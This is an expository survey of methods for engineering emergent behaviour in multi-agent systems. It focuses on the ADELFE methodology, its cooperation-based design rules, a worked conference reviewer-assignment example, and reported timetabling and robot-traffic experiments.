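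These limits apply even to very simple multi-agent systems. In Edmonds and Bryson's example, each agent has a store of tokens, which grows by one every round, and a fixed list of plans. A plan can give tokens to other agents, and the next plan depends on whether one agent's store is empty. With enough agents and plans, such a system can carry out any computation, so no general procedure can determine, for every system of this kind, whether an agent will ever use a given plan.

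These proofs apply as much to single programs as to emergent behaviour, yet programmers still write correct programs from specifications and sometimes prove them correct. The proofs show only that no procedure works in every case, so a particular case may still succeed. They do not rule out checking the conference, because it has a finite number of states, although there are far too many for a model checker such as Spin.

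Edmonds and Bryson have a better practical argument. Working from a formal specification requires the right goals, a specification that achieves them, and a program that meets the specification. But people adapt to a system once it is in use. Software that detects fraud changes the kind of fraud people attempt, so its success makes its original goals out of date. Similarly, if authors learned that the conference assigns papers by keyword, some would choose keywords that lead to lenient reviewers.

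They also quote a saying that programming is 10% design and implementation and 90% debugging, and complain that research on multi-agent systems concentrates on the 10%. They admit that a design-only approach is a "straw man", since everybody debugs. They propose publishing reusable code together with testable hypotheses about its behaviour, and recording the range of conditions, number of runs and statistical significance for each test. For the bargaining rules, a hypothesis might be that workloads end up within one paper of each other in 95% of runs, with 50 to 150 reviewers and conflicts of interest in up to 5% of cases. An organiser with 300 reviewers would then know that nobody had tested the rules at that size.

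### Why emergent properties resist refinement

*Emergent Properties Do Not Refine* (Polack and Stepney, 2005) considers refinement in its strict mathematical sense. The developer writes an abstract description of the system, a more concrete one, and a retrieve relation that matches the states of the two. The developer then proves that each concrete operation has the effect of the abstract operation it implements. If every proof succeeds, the concrete system preserves the specified functions of the abstract one.

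Polack and Stepney find three problems when they try to apply this to gliders. Their specification requires that a small repeated pattern cross a region, and that when two gliders meet, they produce one that continues in the direction of either original.

- The specification is about motion, and a cell's rule is about states and neighbours. Cells do not move, so no operation of a cell corresponds to "the glider moves". Over four steps, the smallest box around the glider shifts by one cell, stays still, shifts by one cell in the other direction, and stays still again.
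- The rule alone does not produce gliders. The developer has to "rig" the starting pattern by putting a known glider on the grid with enough clear space around it, and neither description explains how to find that pattern.
- The finished system never stops, so there is no final output to check. The developer needs a separate monitor that watches the grid for long enough to recognise a glider.

This is a convincing account of gliders, but it does not extend to everything called emergent. Polack and Stepney define emergence by the gap between the two languages, so the claim in their title follows almost directly from the definition. For the bargaining reviewers, the gap is small. The abstract description is a list of workloads, and the retrieve relation counts each reviewer's papers. Each handover of a paper corresponds to an abstract operation that brings two workloads closer together. The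 initial assignment of papers does not need to be specially chosen either, because the bargaining evens out any assignment. Polack and Stepney expect systems with this kind of negative feedback to be easier to start.

Another exception is Mondex, an electronic purse discussed in *Engineering Emergence*, a later paper by Stepney, Polack and Turner. A payment appears to happen in one step, but the purses exchange several messages and adjust their own balances separately. The paper calls the single-step payment a "(weakly) emergent property" of the message rules, and also gives Mondex as an example of a system that developers proved correct by refinement. It limits the failure of refinement to cases where the two languages are sufficiently different, and rejects the view that emergence is too unpredictable to design. *Formal Development of Self-organising Systems* (Smith and Sanders, 2009) reports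 that step-by-step formal development worked satisfactorily in a case study where agents adapt and reach a given configuration on their own.

The given configuration probably helped because it is a precise target, which swarms often lack. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) notes that developers can specify single robots in the usual way, but that specifying a swarm's emergent behaviour remains a challenge. The 2018 survey of robotic systems describes a comparison of four formal languages for this purpose, which concluded that none was sufficient alone and a blend worked best.

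Ordinary refinement is also less orderly than textbooks suggest. Polack and Stepney describe it as repeated guesswork by experienced people, who sometimes adjust the specification afterwards to make the proof work. Developers have to guess the next level of detail in both kinds of development. They can often prove the guess right for conventional software, but they have to run many emergent systems to find out. Fromm's fourth step is correct for those systems, mainly because it includes the word "alone".

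### Emergence by accident

A method that cannot produce emergent behaviour on purpose can still produce it by accident. According to *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), dividing a specification for a whole system into specifications for single agents is usually an approximation, so emergent effects can arise from the division even if the original specification was perfect. In the example with four papers, each agent met its own specification, "take up to two papers that you may review", but paper 4 still received only one review.

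Parunak and Brueckner observe that independently built systems interact on the Internet and in effect form a self-organising system, which engineers then have to manage even though nobody designed it as a whole.

Jennings treats emergent behaviour mainly as a risk with two sources. First, agents decide at run time when and with whom to interact, and a request may lead to acceptance, refusal or a long negotiation. Second, the combined effects of these interactions may not be traceable to any single agent. He accepts emergence in social simulations and markets, where it makes the model more realistic. He also describes how designers restrict agents' interactions and organisation where users need predictability. Some of the protocols designers use come from mechanism design, the branch of game theory that devises rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result.

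For the conference, a designer could have the chair's agent offer each paper in a fixed auction and forbid reviewer agents to exchange papers. This would leave 110 links with the chair in place of the 5,995 pairs of agents that might have bargained. The designer could analyse the auction in advance, and reviewers could not pass a paper around in a loop. But if ten reviewers dropped out, the others could not rearrange the work among themselves, and everything would depend on the chair's agent. According to Weiß, such restrictions reduce autonomy, and with it self-organisation and robustness.

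In 1998, Wooldridge and Jennings similarly advised against using more than ten agents, making agents too complex, or letting them communicate too much. Edmonds and Bryson object that these limits rule out the messy environments where people most need multi-agent systems. Jennings did not consider the restrictions a permanent answer either. He wanted a theory of how an organisation and its agents affect each other, so that designers could keep the flexibility.

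Restrictions also reduce accidental emergence but do not eliminate it. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues warn that unintended emergent effects may always arise, whether or not the designer was aiming for emergence. They call it "antinomic" (self-contradictory) to speak of controlling emergence, but consider some control necessary for using emergence to solve problems.

### The scientific method as an engineering method

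For producing emergent behaviour on purpose, Fromm recommends the scientific method. In his version, the developer:

1. defines the purpose of the system
2. gathers information and reviews existing solutions
3. forms a model of the agents and identifies its parameters
4. plans an experiment and predicts the result
5. runs the experiment and collects data
6. analyses the data
7. draws conclusions and returns to step 3

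The prediction in step 4 distinguishes this from trial and error. Suppose that 40 papers still lack reviewers when the bargaining stops. The developer might suspect that agents accept only papers close to their reviewers' own subjects. If so, the 40 papers should come from subjects with few reviewers. If they are spread over all subjects, the developer can drop that explanation and test another, such as that agents stop bargaining too early. Someone who tried a new rule each time would not learn why the old one had failed.

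Fromm's best example is the search for a self-reproducing automaton, a pattern of cells that makes copies of itself. John von Neumann found one with 29 states per cell, mostly by reasoning and testing a few cases by hand. Edgar Codd used a computer to help find one with only eight. Both began with simple behaviours that they expected to combine into larger units. They defined the cells' rule piece by piece, and went back whenever a partial rule had unwanted consequences.

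The example also depended heavily on von Neumann and Codd themselves, because the seven steps don't specify which simple behaviours to begin with. Fromm concedes that the approach relies on experience and creativity, cannot guarantee a solution, and perhaps does not deserve the name "method". It is not a method by Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández's definition, because it has no notation and no procedure for step 3, where the developer has to come up with the rules. It does give developers a way to find out that a rule is wrong, which is more than most of the six methodologies offer for emergent behaviour. Processes built on simulation add more specific guidance for some of the steps.

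Evolutionary algorithms can automate the guessing. They generate many rules at random, keep the ones whose results are closest to the target, and vary those. Fromm objects that people often cannot understand why the winning rule works. Polack and Stepney add that choosing how to measure closeness also takes trial and error. Bar-Yam (2005), in *About Engineering Complex Systems*, is more favourable to evolutionary methods. He argues that planning by decomposition has fundamental limits because the components depend on one another and the design teams can communicate only so much. He concludes that builders of highly complex systems should copy evolution or market economies instead.

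*Emergence and Engineering* (2011), a blog post that Fromm signed "jofr", proposes a compromise in which the engineer gives up detailed control but imposes a few rigid constraints and "prime directives", and the agents are free to do anything that respects them. Fromm compares this to an employment contract. For the reviewers, the directives could be the limit of six papers and the ban on conflicts of interest, much like safety rules in Gaia. Such directives exclude bad outcomes but do not produce good ones, since agents that refused every paper would break neither rule.

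A designer who wants a good outcome would need a directive that makes agents repair bad situations they notice. ADELFE is based on such a directive. In 2006, Fromm named ADELFE as one of the few methodologies claimed to support emergent behaviour, and added that it "remains to be shown" whether anyone can construct interesting new forms of emergent behaviour that way.

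## Cooperation as the design rule: ADELFE

ADELFE requires every agent to keep its interactions cooperative and to repair them when cooperation fails. This rule comes from the theory of adaptive multi-agent systems (AMAS), which a team at IRIT in Toulouse had used in several programs before it had a methodology. According to Picard's doctoral thesis on ADELFE, *Méthodologie de développement de systèmes multi-agents adaptatifs* (2004), no newcomer had ever built such a system. The team wanted newcomers to be able to do so, and the French economics ministry funded the work from December 2000 to September 2003. "ADELFE" is a French acronym for a toolkit for developing software with emergent functionality.

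### Changing the function by changing the organisation

The designer of an adaptive multi-agent system programs the agents but leaves the function of the whole to emerge. Each agent does part of the work, and what the system does depends on which agents work together. Gleizes and Picard, in *Self-Organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with five agents. Three supply the numbers 2, 10 and 100, one adds and one multiplies. If the multiplier takes 2 and 10, and the adder takes the product and 100, the system outputs 120. If 10 and 100 change places, it outputs 210. Connecting the same five agents in other ways would give 220, 1,002, 1,020 or 1,200.

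To find a solution, the agents therefore have to find the right organisation while the system runs. They cannot compare the current result with the wanted one, because none of them has a representation of the overall function. But each can check whether its own interactions are cooperative. If they are, the agent carries on with its ordinary work, and if it detects a failure, it tries to restore cooperation, usually by changing which agents it interacts with. This changes the organisation, and with it the function of the whole system.

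*Making Self-Organising Adaptive Multiagent Systems Work* (Georgé, Edmonds and Glize, 2004) recommends putting the design effort into how each agent responds to the failures it may meet. Edmonds also proved with Bryson that no general procedure can turn specifications into programs. The AMAS approach fits that result because it does not require a complete specification of the overall function. *Engineering Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2005 chapter on ADELFE, recommends the methodology for complex, open systems that are not well specified.

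Gleizes and Picard describe a cooperative agent as "benevolent and not altruistic", so it helps others without abandoning its own goal. Cooperation can therefore still fail.

### The functional adequacy theorem

The Toulouse team makes a strong claim for this approach. IRIT's description of its work states that the team has shown the collective function to be adequate when every agent acts cooperatively. Behind this claim is the functional adequacy theorem, which dates from 1998 and uses two special terms. A system is functionally adequate if it does the right thing in its environment, in the judgement of an outside observer. A system has a cooperative internal medium if its parts interact cooperatively. The theorem is:

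*For every functionally adequate system, there is at least one system with a cooperative internal medium that performs an equivalent function in the same environment.*

If $A_E(S)$ means that system $S$ is functionally adequate in environment $E$, $C(S')$ that system $S'$ has a cooperative internal medium, and $\equiv_E$ that two systems perform equivalent functions in $E$, this becomes

$$\forall S \; \big( A_E(S) \Rightarrow \exists S' \; ( C(S') \wedge S' \equiv_E S ) \big)$$

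The proof sorts interactions into cooperative ones, which help the other side, antinomic ones, which work against it, and indifferent ones. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A functionally adequate system does nothing antinomic to its environment. The proof takes this as an axiom.
2. All the system's interactions with its environment are therefore cooperative or indifferent. One can construct a second system that keeps the useful interactions and replaces the indifferent ones, so that it cooperates with its environment and still performs an equivalent function.
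3. One then repeats the construction for each part of the system, counting the other parts as that part's environment. The result is a system whose parts all cooperate.

By the theorem, if any program can assign the 200 papers adequately, then some system with cooperating parts can too. A designer can therefore consider only such systems without ruling out an adequate solution.

The theorem provides no method for building that system, because the construction in step 2 starts from a working system, which the designer does not yet have. The theorem also does not limit what the parts may know. If the chair's agent computed the whole assignment and dealt with everyone cooperatively, the system would satisfy the theorem without any emergence.

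Designers also rely on the converse, which the theorem does not state, when they build cooperative agents and expect the whole system to be functionally adequate. Camps, Gleizes and Trouilhet (1998) propose this as a thesis in *Properties Analysis of a Learning Method for Adaptive Systems*: "Any system having a cooperative internal medium is functionally adequate". Gleizes and Picard's diagram of the theorem likewise places all systems with a cooperative internal medium inside the set of functionally adequate ones, and Picard writes that a designer need only ensure that all the agents are cooperative or can become so.

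The argument for the converse is that if the parts of a system help one another and everything outside it that they deal with, the whole system helps its environment. This is plausible if "help" means giving the environment what it needs. But agents can judge only what they perceive. Suppose every paper has its reviews, but 100 reviewers have six papers each and ten have none. Agents that look only for missing reviews will detect no failure, although the organisers wanted an even load.

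Picard also concedes that nobody can prove the agents will converge on a solution, or even stop reorganising, without strongly restrictive assumptions about the environment. The theorem assumes nothing about what cooperation is, Picard acknowledges, though not every definition will do. The theorem therefore cannot show that any particular list of failures is the right one.

In *ADELFE*, an early paper on the methodology, Bernon, Gleizes and colleagues (2002) promise that ADELFE "guarantees that the software is developed according to the AMAS theory". This guarantee covers how the developer works. It would cover the results only if the theory guaranteed them.

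### Seven ways for cooperation to fail

Picard's definition of cooperation follows the agent's cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. An agent is cooperative if and only if

$$c_{per} \wedge c_{dec} \wedge c_{act}$$

where $c_{per}$ means that it can always interpret the signals it receives without ambiguity, $c_{dec}$ that it can apply its skills to the information in them, and $c_{act}$ that the changes it makes benefit its surroundings. If any of the three is false, the agent is in a non-cooperative situation. There are seven types. In the examples below, each agent acts for one paper and looks for reviewers, unlike the reviewer agents of earlier sections. *ADELFE 2.0*, a later description of the methodology, uses agents of this kind in its own conference system.

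| False condition | Situation | What the agent detects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_{per}$ | Incomprehension | it can extract no content from a signal | a reply arrives in a format it cannot read |
| $c_{per}$ | Ambiguity | one signal has several possible meanings | "fine" could accept the paper or only the new deadline |
| $c_{dec}$ | Incompetence | it cannot use the signal in its reasoning | an author asks it about hotel rooms |
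| $c_{dec}$ | Unproductiveness | the signal leads to no conclusion | a reviewer reports for the second time having no free place |
| $c_{act}$ | Concurrency | another agent's action will have the same result | the chair's agent is already seeking the same missing review |
| $c_{act}$ | Conflict | another agent's action is incompatible with its own | two papers need one reviewer's last free place |
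| $c_{act}$ | Uselessness | its action will change nothing | it is about to ask a reviewer who has already refused |

The names are not always used consistently. *SPEM Description of ADELFE Process* (Cossentino and Seidita, 2005) defines concurrency as when several agents want access to an exclusive resource and conflict as when several agents want to carry out the same activity, which is nearly the reverse. By these definitions, two papers that need the same place are a case of concurrency. The agents need the same repair under either name, so the inconsistency does little harm within one project.

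Gleizes and Picard compare these situations to exceptions, the errors that an ordinary program catches and handles while it runs. The failure arises between agents, but a single agent detects and handles it. Agents can also anticipate failures. In one of their examples, robots carry boxes between two rooms through narrow corridors, and two that meet head-on block the traffic. One repair is to give priority to the robot closer to its goal. Each robot also anticipates the problem by remembering where it met others coming the opposite way and avoiding those places.

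The seven types serve as prompts, and the designer has to work out what each one means for a particular agent. Picard describes how Topin and colleagues did this for a simulated ant colony. They started from a model of real ants' behaviour and added cooperative rules for six situations, which turned the ants into "robot-ants":

- A real ant that sees two sources of food is drawn mostly to the larger. A robot-ant goes to the one that other ants are using less, even if it is smaller or further away.
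- A real ant that is exploring may follow another explorer. A robot-ant goes elsewhere, because otherwise both would search the same ground.
- A real ant lays a trail on its way home even if it ran out of time before it was fully loaded. A robot-ant lays none, since the trail would send others to a place with no food left.

Each rule uses only what one ant can perceive, and no ant has a plan for the colony. But the first rule exists because someone realised that a colony does worse if all its ants crowd onto one source. The designer's knowledge of the wanted function shapes the list of failures, even though no agent contains that knowledge. This is compatible with emergence as ADELFE's developers define it, because their definition concerns only what the code depends on. However, the system's success depends on the designer's insight, as it did with Steels's robots.

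Picard calls specifying these situations a thorny problem and asks how a designer can be sure that the list is complete and that the agents have all the skills they need to cooperate. Picard says the definition stays informal because it is independent of any application or programming technique. In 1998, Camps and colleagues had counted independence from the application as a strength because it makes the method easy to implement. Both points are right, because a general definition is easy to apply to a new problem, but the designer has to supply everything specific to that problem.

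### From the environment to a prototype

The original ADELFE has 18 activities in four phases: preliminary requirements, final requirements, analysis and design. Many of the activities are ordinary steps from the Rational Unified Process, such as agreeing the requirements with the customer and drawing class diagrams. The steps that prepare for emergence begin in the final requirements phase.

The designer lists the entities around the system and separates active ones, which act on their own, from passive ones, which are only resources. The designer then characterises the environment with questions from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. *ADELFE 2.0* describes the conference's environment as inaccessible, because nobody can easily know everything about the papers, and as discrete, non-deterministic and dynamic.

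The designer also goes through the use cases looking for failures of cooperation between the system and the people outside it. For the conference, *ADELFE 2.0* finds five:

- at least one paper goes to no reviewer
- the conference accepts too few papers
- the chair's committee disagrees with the allocation
- a reviewer has no paper
- a reviewer disagrees with the allocation

This list of what must not happen is the closest ADELFE comes to specifying the desired overall behaviour. A designer who wanted an even load could add "one reviewer has two more papers than another" to it.

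In the analysis phase, the designer tests whether the AMAS theory suits the problem at all. A tool asks eight questions about the whole system, and the designer answers each on a scale from 0 to 20. *ADELFE 2.0* gives these answers for the conference:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task incompletely specified, or is there no known algorithm? | yes | the task is precisely defined, and algorithms may exist |
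| If several entities are necessary, must they act in a certain order? | yes | some interactions depend on others |
| Do people usually solve such problems by repeated attempts? | no | there is no need |
| Does the environment change? | yes | authors, reviewers and papers come and go |
| Is the system physically or functionally distributed? | yes and no | the people are in different places, but the calculation need not be |
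| Does it need many entities? | yes | some conferences are large |
| Is it non-linear, so that a small local change can have a large overall effect? | rather yes | there are many interactions, and the system is open |
| Can components appear or disappear? | yes | authors, reviewers and papers come and go |

The first answer contradicts the reason given for it, and the same fact explains the "yes" in the fourth and last rows. A stricter designer might conclude that the conference is a weak candidate. Few methodologies tell designers when not to use them, but *ADELFE 2.0* warns that an adaptive system can be useless if the designer already knows the required algorithm, the task is simple or the system is closed. PosoMAS has adopted the test, and its *Confirm the Adequacy of a MAS Approach* lists the same grounds for rejecting an adaptive system. If a system fails the test, the designer should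 use a process other than ADELFE.

Three further questions apply to single components. In the version given in PosoMAS's *Multi-Agent System Adequacy Synthesis* (2014), the designer asks whether a component has only limited rationality, whether it is "big" and needs complex abilities, and whether its behaviour may evolve. If so, the designer may build that component as an adaptive multi-agent system itself. ABROSE, an online broker that the Toulouse team worked on, has this structure. Each user has an agent that looks for suitable service providers. That agent contains a network of smaller agents, one for each term in the user's requests. The network changes as the user makes requests, and the user's judgements of the suggestions also change which contacts the larger agent proposes.

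Next, the designer decides which entities are agents. Candidates are active, have their own goals, can negotiate, and may run into failures of cooperation. *ADELFE 2.0* starts with six active entities for the conference and finds three more possible failures among them: a paper finds no review, several papers want the same rank, and two sessions select the same paper. It therefore makes papers and sessions the agents.

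Picard admits that identifying the agents can be hard for beginners. In the ant colony, the agents are obviously the ants. But in STAFF, a flood-forecasting program, each agent forecasts the water level a different number of hours ahead. Specialists in the theory devised that division, and a newcomer would be unlikely to think of it.

In the design phase, the developer fills in a standard set of modules for each type of agent:

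- skills, which are its knowledge of its own task
- representations, which are its beliefs about itself, other agents and the environment
- aptitudes, which are its ways of reasoning about this knowledge
- interaction languages, which let it perceive, act and send messages
- a cooperation module, with the non-cooperative situations and the actions that repair them

Some agents also have physical characteristics, such as weight or speed. An agent's aptitudes propose the next step towards its goal, but its cooperation module may propose a different one. In the box-carrying robots, the cooperation module's proposal takes precedence, so a robot heading for the next room will step aside for an oncoming robot even though this takes it no closer to its goal.

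The developer then tests the agents with a fast prototype before the full program is written. In the original version, OpenTool turns the protocol diagrams into state machines, and the developer sets up a few agents in a diagram, scripts some of their methods and runs the simulation. If two agents get stuck, a situation is missing or a repair is bad, and the developer goes back to the cooperation module. This is still rule tuning, but the seven types help the developer decide where to look. Prototyping does not show whether the list is complete.

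### What ADELFE 2.0 changed

Ten years of use and research led the team to revise the process, but the cooperative agent at its centre remained.

| | Original version | ADELFE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | four, with implementation and testing to follow | five, including implementation |
| Activities | 18 | 21, which produce or refine 12 documents and models |
| Tests of suitability | one activity, before the designer identifies the agents | three: whether the problem needs agents at all, whether it needs an adaptive system, and whether any single agent does |
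| Design of behaviour | one activity for the whole agent | separate activities for ordinary and cooperative behaviour |
| Notation | UML with nine added labels, and AUML protocol diagrams | UML2, with AMASML for cooperative agents and SpeADL for software components |
| Code | no dedicated phase | tools generate part of it in Java |

The new order of the tests corrects an oddity in the original, which required the designer to consider whether any agents should themselves be adaptive systems before deciding what the agents were.

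Separating ordinary from cooperative behaviour also makes the design easier to check. A paper agent's ordinary behaviour moves the paper from "submitted" to "reviewing" once it has found all its reviewers, then to "reviewed", and then to "accepted" or "rejected". Its cooperative behaviour covers what happens if several paper agents seek the same review or compete for acceptance. A developer can test the ordinary behaviour alone, then add the cooperative behaviour and see what changes.

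AMASML is a modelling language for adaptive systems, with one part for the system in its environment, one for the agent and one for the cooperation rules. Tools can transform these models into a component architecture and then into code, but developers still write the repairs themselves. *ADELFE 2.0* also leaves out the team's work on simulation, formal methods and reusable patterns, which it describes as not yet mature enough. A designer would need simulation and formal methods to find out whether a set of repairs converges, so the revision does not close the gap that the theorem leaves.

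### Papers that book reviewers

A small version of the conference illustrates the gap. Suppose two papers need one review each, and reviewers 1 and 2 can each take one paper. Paper A suits either reviewer, but paper B suits only reviewer 1. Paper A's agent starts first and books reviewer 1.

If reviewers serve papers in the order they arrive, paper B's agent asks reviewer 1 and is refused. It has no other reviewer to ask, so it stops. Paper B has no review and reviewer 2 has no paper, although a complete assignment was possible.

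For a cooperative agent, the refusal starts a repair:

1. B's agent detects a conflict, because its booking and A's are incompatible.
2. It contacts A's agent and reports that it has no other suitable reviewer.
3. A's agent checks its own options and finds that reviewer 2 is suitable and free.
4. A's agent books reviewer 2 and then releases reviewer 1.
5. B's agent books reviewer 1.

Both papers now have a review. No agent had a list of all the papers and reviewers, and A's agent needed to know only its own two options and one fact about B. The repair is benevolent rather than altruistic, since A loses nothing. If A had suited only reviewer 1, giving way would just have moved the failure from B to A.

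We now add paper C, which suits reviewer 2 or a third reviewer and is already assigned to reviewer 2. The third reviewer is free and can take one paper.

| Paper | Suitable reviewers | Current booking | Booking in a complete assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | none | 1 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |

When B's agent asks A's agent to move, A's agent finds reviewer 2 taken, so the repair rule has to determine whether it may in turn ask C's agent to move. If agents look only for free places, A's agent cannot help, and all three agents stop with paper B unassigned and reviewer 3 idle. Picard maintains that cooperation, unlike neural networks or genetic algorithms, introduces no bias that would trap a system in such a state. Cooperation under this rule does introduce one, so whether Picard is right depends on the repairs the designer has chosen.

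If A may ask, the rule must also determine who gives way. Counting suitable reviewers produces a tie because both agents have two. If the rule counts free alternatives, C has one and A has none, so C should move to reviewer 3. This count would fail if a fourth paper held reviewer 3 and could move to a fourth reviewer. C would then have no free alternative, and its agent would have to pass the request on rather than refuse it.

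Gleizes and Picard describe a system for assigning radio frequencies in which the same question arises. Each agent calculates how difficult its situation is and compares the result with its neighbours'. The agent in the most difficult situation changes its frequency, but an agent that has had two turns in a row must wait. They describe the measure of difficulty as a heuristic that the designers found empirically. *ADELFE 2.0* similarly gives each agent a "criticality", which represents how urgent its own needs are. Among the papers, B would be the most critical because it has no review, and C the least because it has somewhere else to go.

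A's agent should keep reviewer 1 until it has secured reviewer 2, and C's should keep reviewer 2 until it has secured reviewer 3. The request therefore goes from B to A to C, after which C releases reviewer 2 and then A releases reviewer 1. The request must also list the papers that have already received it, or two agents could endlessly ask each other to move. If reviewer 3 then falls ill, three papers need the two remaining places and no repair can succeed, so the agents need a rule to stop and report the shortage to the chair.

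Finally, C may suit reviewer 2 much better than reviewer 3, and the designer then has to decide how much worse off C may become for B's sake. In *Model and Analysis of Local Decision Based on Cooperative Self-Organization for Problem Solving*, Picard and Glize (2006) stress how difficult it is to define cooperation and the means of restoring it, and examine two kinds of behaviour on the boundary between altruism and selfishness. The seven types of situation help the designer notice the conflict between A and C, but not resolve it.

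In this problem, a designer can do better than trial and error. Mathematicians call the chain from B through reviewer 1, A, reviewer 2 and C to reviewer 3 an augmenting path. Claude Berge proved in 1957 that an assignment covers as many papers as possible exactly when no such chain remains. Each successful repair gives one more paper a review and takes none away, so with 200 papers that need one review each, there can be at most 200 successful repairs. If the agents handle one request at a time and try every chain before giving up, they will cover as many papers as possible.

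Picard expects convergence proofs of this kind to need strong assumptions, and this one requires that the reviewers not change during the repairs and that the agents ignore how well each paper fits its reviewer. The proof comes from the mathematics of matching and does not use the functional adequacy theorem. A designer who knows the proof also knows an algorithm for the task, which, by ADELFE's first question, is a reason not to build an adaptive system. A central program could follow the same chains, so the cooperative version has an advantage mainly where no single program should hold everyone's conflicts of interest.

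## Evidence from systems built with ADELFE

The Toulouse team has used ADELFE for timetables, robots, mechanical design and biology, and Picard reports measurements for two of these systems. The timetabling program recovers quickly when agents leave or join, but Picard did not compare it with any other method. The simulated robots formed one-way traffic although they had no rule for it. This is good evidence of useful emergent behaviour, although robots following a fixed route moved more boxes.

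### Agents that book classes

ETTO (Emergent Time Tabling Organisation) is a program that finds times and rooms for classes. ADELFE's teaching material uses it as the example for every step, so it is not an independent test of the method.

Picard first made each teacher and each group of students an agent. ADELFE's questions about single components then showed that these agents had too many goals to pursue at once, since a teacher needs a place for every class. Picard went through the process again and gave each teacher and each group a booking agent for each of their classes, so every class has two. The two move around a grid in which each cell is a room at a certain time, looking for each other and for a free cell.

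Each constraint has a weight, which is the cost of breaking it, and each booking agent tries to keep its own cost low. To find the non-cooperative situations, Picard drew up a table that crosses the steps of an agent's cycle (perceive, decide, act) with the states the agent can be in, such as having a partner but no room. This produced six situations: three about bookings, two about partners and one about messages. The agents' rules include the following:

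- If two agents want the same cell, the one that costs the whole system less gets it.
- An agent without a booking takes any suitable cell, whatever the cost. After that, it moves only to cheaper ones.
- An agent that keeps failing to find a place gradually gains priority, until it can displace agents that could go elsewhere.
- Agents tell each other about possible partners.

The third rule would probably help paper B, whose only suitable reviewer was taken in the reviewing example. Its agent would gain priority until another agent had to give way, without needing to know which agents could move.

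### Results of the timetabling tests

The first test has three teachers, three groups and two days of four slots. Each group has two classes with each teacher, which makes 18 classes. Each teacher has six classes to teach and six available slots, so only the groups have spare slots, although Picard calls the problem under-constrained. The second test adds limits on rooms and projectors, and the agents have to break some constraints. In the other tests, agents leave or join after the program has found a timetable.

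| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 18 classes, with enough rooms | no constraint broken after 67 steps |
| limited rooms and projectors | two room constraints broken, at a cost of 5 each, after 265 steps; some solutions took over 1,000 |
| one booking agent leaves, and a new one joins later | a solution again within 7 steps of the new agent's arrival |
| eight booking agents leave, as if a teacher had resigned | a new solution within 7 steps |

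Picard also tried larger problems, with up to 64 classes. The number of steps peaked at about eight agents and then fell slightly, because agents in a crowded grid find partners more easily.

The quick recoveries are the best result, since they show that the agents repair a timetable without starting again. A teacher who leaves also frees some cells, though, which makes the problem easier. Closing a room and making its classes find new places would be a harder test, but Picard had not yet programmed changes to rooms.

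Picard reports no run with the cooperation rules switched off. The agents choose the next cell to explore at random, so some of the success may be due to random search. A version with random moves and first-come, first-served bookings would have shown how much the rules add. Picard left the comparison with conventional timetabling methods for later work.

ETTO sometimes settled on a mediocre timetable, and adding a surplus agent helped because it made the other agents move. This counts against Picard's view that cooperation introduces no bias that could trap a system in a poor state.

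The timetable meets De Wolf and Holvoet's definition of emergence, because no agent holds the whole of it. The agents therefore cannot tell when they have finished, so they keep exploring and a person has to decide which timetable to use. But ETTO is also an ordinary distributed search. Its overall requirement is that every class has a partner, a room and a time at a low total cost. The developer can divide this requirement among the booking agents, which is not possible with an even load among reviewers.

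### Robots that form one-way traffic

The second study uses the box-carrying robots. Picard simulated 300 of them in two rooms joined by two corridors, each 30 cells long and one cell wide. A robot sees five cells ahead, moves one cell per step and cannot send messages. It knows where to pick up and drop boxes. It also knows its own exact position, which Picard considers the weakest point of the design.

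Picard compared three sets of rules:

- Individualist robots head straight for their goal.
- Unblocking robots also step aside when they meet head-on or, if they can't, let the one closer to its goal pass.
- Anticipating robots have these repairs too, but they also step aside as soon as they see a robot with the opposite goal. Each keeps private markers that repel it from such places. A marker starts with a strength of 400 and loses 1 per step, so it disappears after 400 steps unless the robot renews it.

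The individualist robots jammed in every run. The unblocking robots kept working at a steady rate. The anticipating robots delivered about 20,000 boxes in 100,000 steps, at least 30% more than the unblocking robots.

With anticipation, each corridor also came to serve only one direction, probably because small differences reinforce themselves. If, by chance, more loaded robots come out of the left corridor, empty robots meet them there, mark the place and turn to the right corridor. Loaded robots then meet more empty ones on the right, so they mark that side and keep to the left. The direction each corridor serves varies from run to run.

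This is emergence by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition. The pattern forms as the system runs and persists, and no robot has any representation of a corridor or a traffic direction. It is probably weakly emergent in Bedau's sense as well, since small differences at the start determine the directions. Unlike the timetable, it is not a search for something that the developer divided among the agents, because no robot has the job of making any part of a corridor one-way. (Picard calls the emergence "weak" for another reason, which is that the robots do not know how many boxes they have delivered and so get no feedback from the total.)

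Picard and Gleizes's *An Agent Architecture to Design Self-Organizing Collectives* reported that robots in an earlier version also dedicated corridors to specific directions. Those robots did represent corridors, since they had behaviours such as "cross corridor X". According to Picard's thesis, the corridors in that version still had two-way traffic, with only a preference for one direction. The later robots formed a clearer pattern with less knowledge.

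### How efficient the traffic was

Picard calculates that a robot with a clear path needs 220 steps on average for a round trip. If robots keep one free cell between them, 110 fit on the route, and in 100,000 steps they could deliver

$$110 \times \frac{100{,}000}{220} = 50{,}000 \text{ boxes}$$

In the simulation, 110 cooperative robots made 6,200 deliveries, about an eighth of the maximum of 50,000. The 300 robots made two-fifths of the maximum, which was also 50,000 for them because at this spacing a corridor lets through only one robot every two steps. Picard points out that the average round trip fell from 1,826 steps to 1,485 as the number of robots rose from 110 to 300. That is still almost seven times as long as an unobstructed robot's trip.

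In *Cooperative Self-Organization to Design Robust and Adaptive Collectives* (2005), Picard and Gleizes added a tougher baseline. They programmed robots to follow a fixed route from the pick-up zone through the first corridor to the drop zone, then back through the second corridor. These robots delivered more boxes than the cooperative ones. The fixed route is the better choice if the designer knows the building and it does not change.

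Cooperation should work better than a fixed route when the building changes. In another simulation, Picard and Gleizes used four corridors and closed two of them at random every 10,000 steps. The robots took about 2,000 steps to form new one-way traffic each time, and they delivered roughly as many boxes as in the unchanging building, although the closures trapped some of them. The traffic here is self-organising as well as emergent. Picard and Gleizes don't report testing the fixed route in this setting, but it would presumably fail whenever one of its two corridors closed.

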